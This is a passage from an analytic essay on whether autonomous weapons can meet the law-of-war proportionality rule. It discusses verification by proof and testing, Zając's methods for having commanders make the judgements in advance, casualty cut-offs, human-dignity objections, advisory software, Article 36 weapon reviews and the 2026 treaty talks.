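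However, both cars would get the same result on proportionality. A critic can fairly say that nobody could verify that an opaque drone complies with double effect as a whole. But the proportionality condition doesn't refer to the drone's intentions, so the critic needs a different reason to call compliance with that condition unverifiable, and the values and γ provide one.

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, apply the same approach to software that would lock a gun when using it would be wrong. In two simple simulations, their program took less than a second to prove that it must lock an attacker's gun, and three seconds to prove that it must not lock the gun of a police officer who was shooting the attacker. The proofs are easy to compute on an ordinary laptop, but supplying their premises is hard because they must state what the person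 holding the gun intends.

### Combining proofs with tests

Engineers can use proofs to check the rule a weapon follows and tests to check the information it uses. Tests are better suited to the information than to the final judgement, because the information consists of facts, such as whether people were at home, that someone can often check afterwards.

A reasonable estimate can be wrong in a particular case, but testers can judge how good the estimates are by comparing them with the facts over many cases. If the drone gives a probability of 0.8 that people are at home in each of 1,000 houses, people should be at home in about 800 of them. If they are at home in 950, the drone is underestimating the danger.

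Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to combine proof and testing, which is to assume that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the proof is false. Suppose a proof shows that the drone never fires if its count of the people present implies two or more expected deaths. Suppose also that 2,995 trials without an undercount show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it undercounts people in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. Even if every undercount led the drone to break the two-death limit, we could be 95 per cent confident that undercounts would cause this in fewer than 1 case in 1,000, as long as the houses resemble those in the trials and the rest of the prediction is sound.

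Such tests and proofs are much better evidence than a list of successful strikes, and they don't require anyone to settle whether the drone has intentions. But if the engineers changed the limit from two deaths to twenty, the drone would pass the same counting tests, and the same kind of proof would still be valid.

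## Restricting the machine so that a person makes the judgement

Tests and proofs can establish that a drone keeps to a limit, but not that the limit is a good one. An army could therefore have a commander decide how much civilian harm is excessive, and have the drone only carry out her decision. Zając argues for this approach. He agrees with the critics that software below human-level intelligence can't judge whether harm is excessive. He is also wary of training machines to imitate such judgements, partly because lawyers and ethicists may not have enough correctly decided cases for the training. He instead proposes three methods by which people could make the judgements for the machine ahead of time.

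### Attacks where no civilians are present

An attack raises the question of proportionality only if civilians or their property are close enough to be harmed and precautions can't remove the danger. So an army could limit autonomous weapons to places where there are no civilians or civilian property to protect. Zając thinks this would still allow almost all attacks on aircraft, most attacks on ships, and some attacks on land, in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. Amoroso suggests that such tight limits would make the weapons pointlessly expensive. Zając replies that military planners want control of the air and sea most, and that the same jet could fly itself in empty skies and carry a pilot on a complicated attack near a town.

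A commander can apply the method in two ways. She can limit the drone to an area and a period in which she expects no civilians, which would keep it away from the house with the launcher beside it. Or she can let it fly anywhere and set it to hold fire when it detects civilians. It could then find the launcher, but it would hold fire because there is a 0.8 probability that the family is at home. In both cases, the launcher fires on the town unless somebody else stops it.

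With the marked area, engineers only have to show that the drone stays inside it and stops when the time is up. The rest depends on whether the commander was right about who would be there. Engineers have much more to show if the drone has to detect civilians. Suppose it finds 1,000 launchers, 100 of them near civilians, and overlooks the civilians in 2 per cent of those 100 cases. It then attacks two launchers without anyone having weighed the danger to the people nearby.

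"No civilians" also cannot mean no chance of any. If the drone may fire whenever it estimates at most a 1 per cent chance that the family is at home, it may accept up to 0.01 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.02 expected deaths. Zając would ignore negligible harm, although his examples are a felled tree and a pothole. Choosing the 1 per cent threshold is itself a small proportionality judgement, but a person makes it, and it is much easier than deciding about 1.6 expected deaths.

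A desert with no civilians in it may still have soldiers in it. Biggar notes that keeping civilians out of the area doesn't stop a weapon from killing combatants needlessly or failing to recognise that they are surrendering. If the launcher's crew has climbed out and is walking away with raised hands, proportionality doesn't apply to them because it protects civilians, but attacking them would still be unlawful.

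Zając discusses a different case, in which a whole enemy force is about to surrender. A commander who knows this can stop using the drones, and a drone she can't reach is in the same position as a soldier who hasn't heard the news. The comparison is fair for news, which reaches soldiers and drones in the same way, but a soldier could see the crew's raised hands without any news. The first method may therefore solve the problem of proportionality and still leave a weapon that armies shouldn't use near people.

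### Strikes that a commander has already judged

The second method is for a particular target that a commander has chosen. Senior commanders already judge important strikes in advance, because they know what the target is worth to the whole campaign. They set a limit on the harm they would accept and send a pilot who may know little about why the target matters. Zając thinks a drone could take the pilot's place. It would estimate the harm on arrival and attack only if the estimate was within the limit. He sees no moral difference between sending a pilot and sending a drone, and he thinks the drone has one advantage, since a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may lower the estimate to fit the limit.

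Suppose a commander finds the launcher in a surveillance picture at 9:00. She values it at 12 points and counts each expected death as 5, so she could accept 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 expected deaths, but she sets a limit of two to be careful. The drone arrives at 10:30, predicts 1.6 deaths and fires. Nobody has to show that the drone can judge how many deaths are too many, because the commander has already made that judgement. Somebody still has to show that the drone can tell this launcher from others, that its estimates are sound, and that it stays within the limit. Testing suits the first two and proof suits the third.

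But judgements become outdated. If the launcher has used up most of its rockets by ten o'clock, destroying it may be worth only 4 points, and the limit should fall to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 deaths. The drone still fires because it has updated the expected harm but not the military advantage.

Zając answers that every such judgement has an "expiry date", which depends on the target. A railway line that supplies the enemy will probably matter just as much tomorrow, while a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may stop mattering within an hour. If the drone strikes before the judgement expires, he thinks the delay is no worse than the one between firing a torpedo and hitting a ship. If circumstances change unexpectedly, the drone is like a pilot or a submarine crew out of contact and acting on old orders.

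The comparison with a torpedo works well for delays of a few minutes. The comparison with a pilot works less well, because a pilot might see that the launch tubes are empty and turn back without waiting for new orders. As with the fenced minefield, the commander's intention is enough only while little can happen that she hasn't considered. This period may be a day for a railway line, but for a launcher that fires and drives off, it may be so short that the commander could almost as well direct the strike herself.

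### A limit for each type of target

The third method is meant for encounters like the one in the original case, where the drone was out of contact when it came across a launcher that nobody had picked out in advance. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a typical tank, artillery piece or air-defence vehicle in a given sector. Zając calls these limits "price tags". He proposes them for wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear down the other's equipment and destroying a tank is nearly always worth something.

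The limit on expected deaths reflects only that minimum value. A drone can't tell whether a particular tank is blocking an important road, so it counts any such extra advantage as zero and is more cautious than a person would be. Suppose the limit for a launcher is one expected death. If the launcher is beside the house, the drone can't use the large warhead, which would cause an expected 1.6 deaths, but it can use the small one, which would cause 0.32. If it carried only the large one, it would hold fire even if the launcher was about to hit a crowded square.

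Zając accepts that armies would miss some opportunities under his restrictions, and he welcomes the greater caution. A missed opportunity is easier to accept when it lets an enemy tank survive than when it endangers people in the town. The value assigned to a typical launcher doesn't include that danger.

Several lawyers reject putting a number on how many civilian deaths a target is worth. Markus Wagner objects that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar station at a particular moment will be worth. Zając accepts this objection to figures fixed before the war, but not to figures that commanders set a few hours before the attack. Louise Doswald-Beck objects that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody can defend a figure like 241, but he thinks reasonable people would nearly always call a hundred deaths excessive for one tank,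 and would usually accept one death.

The experiment by Statman and colleagues supports both of them to some extent. The academics in it agreed about extreme cases, but the middle half of their limits for the small air base ranged from 15 to 100 deaths. A commander who wanted to avoid the dispute would have to set her limit below 15. This would also bring her close to Haque's rule against attacks that are not clearly proportionate, a rule Zając believes his methods can satisfy.

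Amoroso objects that a price tag ignores who the victims are, and he would give extra weight to children. Zając refuses to rank civilians' lives because he fears that people would come to see those ranked lower as acceptable targets. He also denies that it is inhuman to follow a formula that conscientious people drew up beforehand. He points out that few people would have left the distribution of COVID vaccines to each local doctor's intuition.

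The drone would still have to recognise the right type of equipment and judge whether it works. Zając expects machines to attack some abandoned or broken-down vehicles, and says that commanders must allow for this. If one launcher in four is a wreck and the drone can't tell which, an attack brings on average only three quarters of the advantage of destroying a working launcher. The commander should then lower the limit from 1 expected death to about 0.75. To do this, she needs to know how often the drone makes this mistake.

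### How a limit becomes a quota

The United States and some of its allies have already used a fixed number of this kind, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which Dorsey (2025) describes in *Proportionality under Pressure*. If the expected number of civilian deaths is below the cut-off, officers may authorise a strike without asking anyone more senior. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the cut-off was 30 deaths.

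A cut-off determines who decides on an attack but leaves open whether the attack is proportionate. Killing 29 civilians to destroy one lorry would fall below the threshold and still be plainly excessive. Dorsey fears that a number nevertheless turns a careful judgement into a calculation that commanders rubber-stamp. She cites an Israeli source who told +972 Magazine that forces in Gaza could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two without special permission, even if the strike killed 20 civilians. The source said that proportionality did not exist in practice. If this account is accurate, a limit on civilian deaths had become permission to kill up to that number for every target.

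The danger is greater with the drone. An officer is supposed to judge each attack below the cut-off, even if he neglects to, but once the drone is out of contact there is no such officer, and the cut-off is the only test of whether an attack is proportionate. Harm can also add up across strikes. If drones destroy 40 launchers at an expected 0.9 deaths each, every strike is within a limit of one death, but the expected total is 36 and nobody has decided whether that is acceptable. Zając quotes the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which says that a coordinated attack in many places "can only be judged in its entirety". A fleet of drones hunting launchers along a front closely resembles such an attack.

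Zając's price tags are less crude than the practice Dorsey criticises. They apply to one sector for a few days, and he suggests software could adjust them as the battle changes, for example according to how many targets the army has already destroyed. Commanders could also set a limit for the whole operation and require the drone to choose the least harmful option even when every option is within its limit. Those rules would do much to stop the limit becoming a quota. But they wouldn't make anyone consider this particular house, and a critic who thinks the family is owed that consideration will find any price tag inadequate.

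### The choice not to attack

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object even to a weapon that always obeys the law. They point out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. One of the examples they take from Walzer is George Orwell, who chose not to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers as he ran. If an army orders its weapons to attack every lawful target they find, it requires attacks that the law only permits.

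In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, Shany and Shereshevsky argue that war is less inhumane partly because armies cause less harm than the law allows, and that autonomous weapons could close this gap.

A fairly good answer to this part of the argument is that a commander can order a drone to do less than the law allows. Zając's price tags would often limit a drone in this way because they leave out any extra advantage. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that weapons with such limits would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build them.

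They also appeal to human dignity. While a person controls the weapon, both sides can believe that the outcome is still open, because the person may decide not to fire out of pity or even on a whim. They think that with an autonomous weapon the outcome is fixed in advance, even if the weapon is programmed to show restraint.

An open outcome probably doesn't matter in itself. Engineers could have the drone spare one lawful target in ten at random. The outcome would then be open, but hardly anyone would think this respected the dignity of the people below. A person's choice must be what matters, and the commander who launches the drone does choose. Shany and Shereshevsky also want someone to be able to intervene during the attack. A gunner can't call back a shell either, but he at least chose its target, whereas nobody chose this launcher as the drone's target.

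Restraint also has different consequences when the target is about to kill people. Orwell's mercy harmed nobody as far as he could see, but a pilot who spares the launcher's crew leaves the town under fire. Shany and Shereshevsky don't treat their objection as absolute, and accept that autonomous weapons might reduce suffering enough to outweigh the loss of choice. Their argument raises the standard that such weapons have to meet, even if somebody had shown that the drone's judgement was excellent.

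### Software that advises a commander

If the drone can stay in radio contact, its software could send an officer the estimate and leave the decision to her. Shany and Shereshevsky think this mostly answers their objection, because an officer who relies heavily on recommendations can still decline to attack. They are also unsure how much evidence there is that officers approve whatever the software suggests.

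Dorsey is more worried, because people tend to trust automated recommendations too much (automation bias) and may adjust their own estimates around the first number they see (anchoring). In the targeting process Dorsey describes, staff compare weapons and estimate harm before the commander decides, so a figure of 1.6 deaths could influence her even if later information pointed to three. If she follows the software for long enough, she may lose the ability to judge without it. Dorsey thinks the judgement is meant to be difficult because so much is at stake.

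The evidence for anchoring is mixed. Mentioning 30 deaths had no clear effect in the experiment by Statman and colleagues. But their participants weren't in a hurry, and a number in a questionnaire carries less authority than an estimate from a system the army has bought and approved. An officer who approves 80 targets in an hour has 45 seconds for each. Whatever the software shows her, she can do little more in that time than check for obvious mistakes.

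The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock (2024), in *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard*, argues that software which recommends whether an attack is proportionate is unfit for purpose. A proportionality assessment is legal reasoning, she says, and the software reaches its answer in a substantively different way. Suppose the software reports that the strike on the launcher closely resembles past strikes that commanders approved. The officer then knows what other people did, but the report gives her no reason to think that destroying this launcher would justify endangering this family. Woodcock also thinks that software which only supplies intelligence can distort the legal reasoning if it is unreliable, biased or opaque.

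Chapa argues that more accurate predictions of harm can improve human judgement, because a commander can weigh the harm properly only if she knows roughly how large it is. Suppose she believes the house has a 0.5 chance of collapsing, and better software shows that the chance is 0.9. The expected deaths rise from 1.6 to 0.8 × 0.9 × 4 = 2.88, or 14.4 points at 5 points each. If she values the launcher at 12 points, she would rightly change her mind and hold fire.

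Woodcock and Chapa mostly discuss different outputs, so an army could follow both. It could use software to estimate the harm and leave out any recommendation about whether the harm is excessive. To reduce anchoring, it could show the officer the estimate only after she has written down how many deaths she would accept. That would take longer than 45 seconds, and armies that buy such software for its speed may not accept the delay.

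### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, as with blinding lasers, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They consider its expected use and don't have to foresee every possible misuse. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States never ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

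Reviewers of an ordinary bomb can largely leave proportionality to the commander who will use it. If a drone will make the judgement itself, they have to establish in advance that it will judge acceptably in situations they can't list. Zając's methods make their task much more manageable. Reviewers can approve the drone only for marked areas, or only with a limit set by a commander, and then check whether it detects civilians, respects the limit and stops on time. Zając says that empirical tests would have to prove compliance before anyone could permissibly use these weapons.

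Even this narrower review is hard to apply to trained systems. A bomb that passed review in 2020 will be the same in 2026, but developers may retrain a drone's software within weeks. Reviewing every version would mean repeating thousands of trials each time. Reviewers could examine only the important changes, but they would need to know which ones those are, and training data meant to help a drone recognise lorries may also make it worse at recognising children.

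It can also be unclear what the reviewers should review. Under a UN expert group's new description, a single autonomous weapon can consist of several weapons working together with other technology. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow, so it is not always possible to say in advance which parts make up the system. The description also covers whatever is capable of identifying and engaging a target. Read literally, it might require an Article 36 review of equipment that is not a weapon, such as the distant computer that tells the drone whether the family is at home. The group may not have intended this.

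### National policy and the treaty talks at the end of 2026

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense rewrote in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use, unless the department waives this for an urgent need. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for instructions. That rule partly resembles Zając's first two methods, but the directive doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate when a family is beside the target.

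Nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions. Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo came two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

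International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On September 4, 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a report setting out elements of a possible instrument on these weapons. A post on EJIL:Talk! describes the report as a diplomatic breakthrough but its description of the weapons as only a partial success. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International, calls the report heavily watered down.

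A review conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting one or being open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

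Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, and by two in the morning the draft left open whether it would be binding at all. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been dropped by half past three. In the final text of November 21, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while campaigners said it merely postponed the problem for two years.

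The ICRC said it regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to Jurist, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, places, duration and scale, and human supervisors who can switch the weapon off in time. It suggests, for example, using such weapons only where no civilians are present, which is Zając's first method. The drone could then attack launchers in the desert but would have to leave the one beside the house to somebody else.
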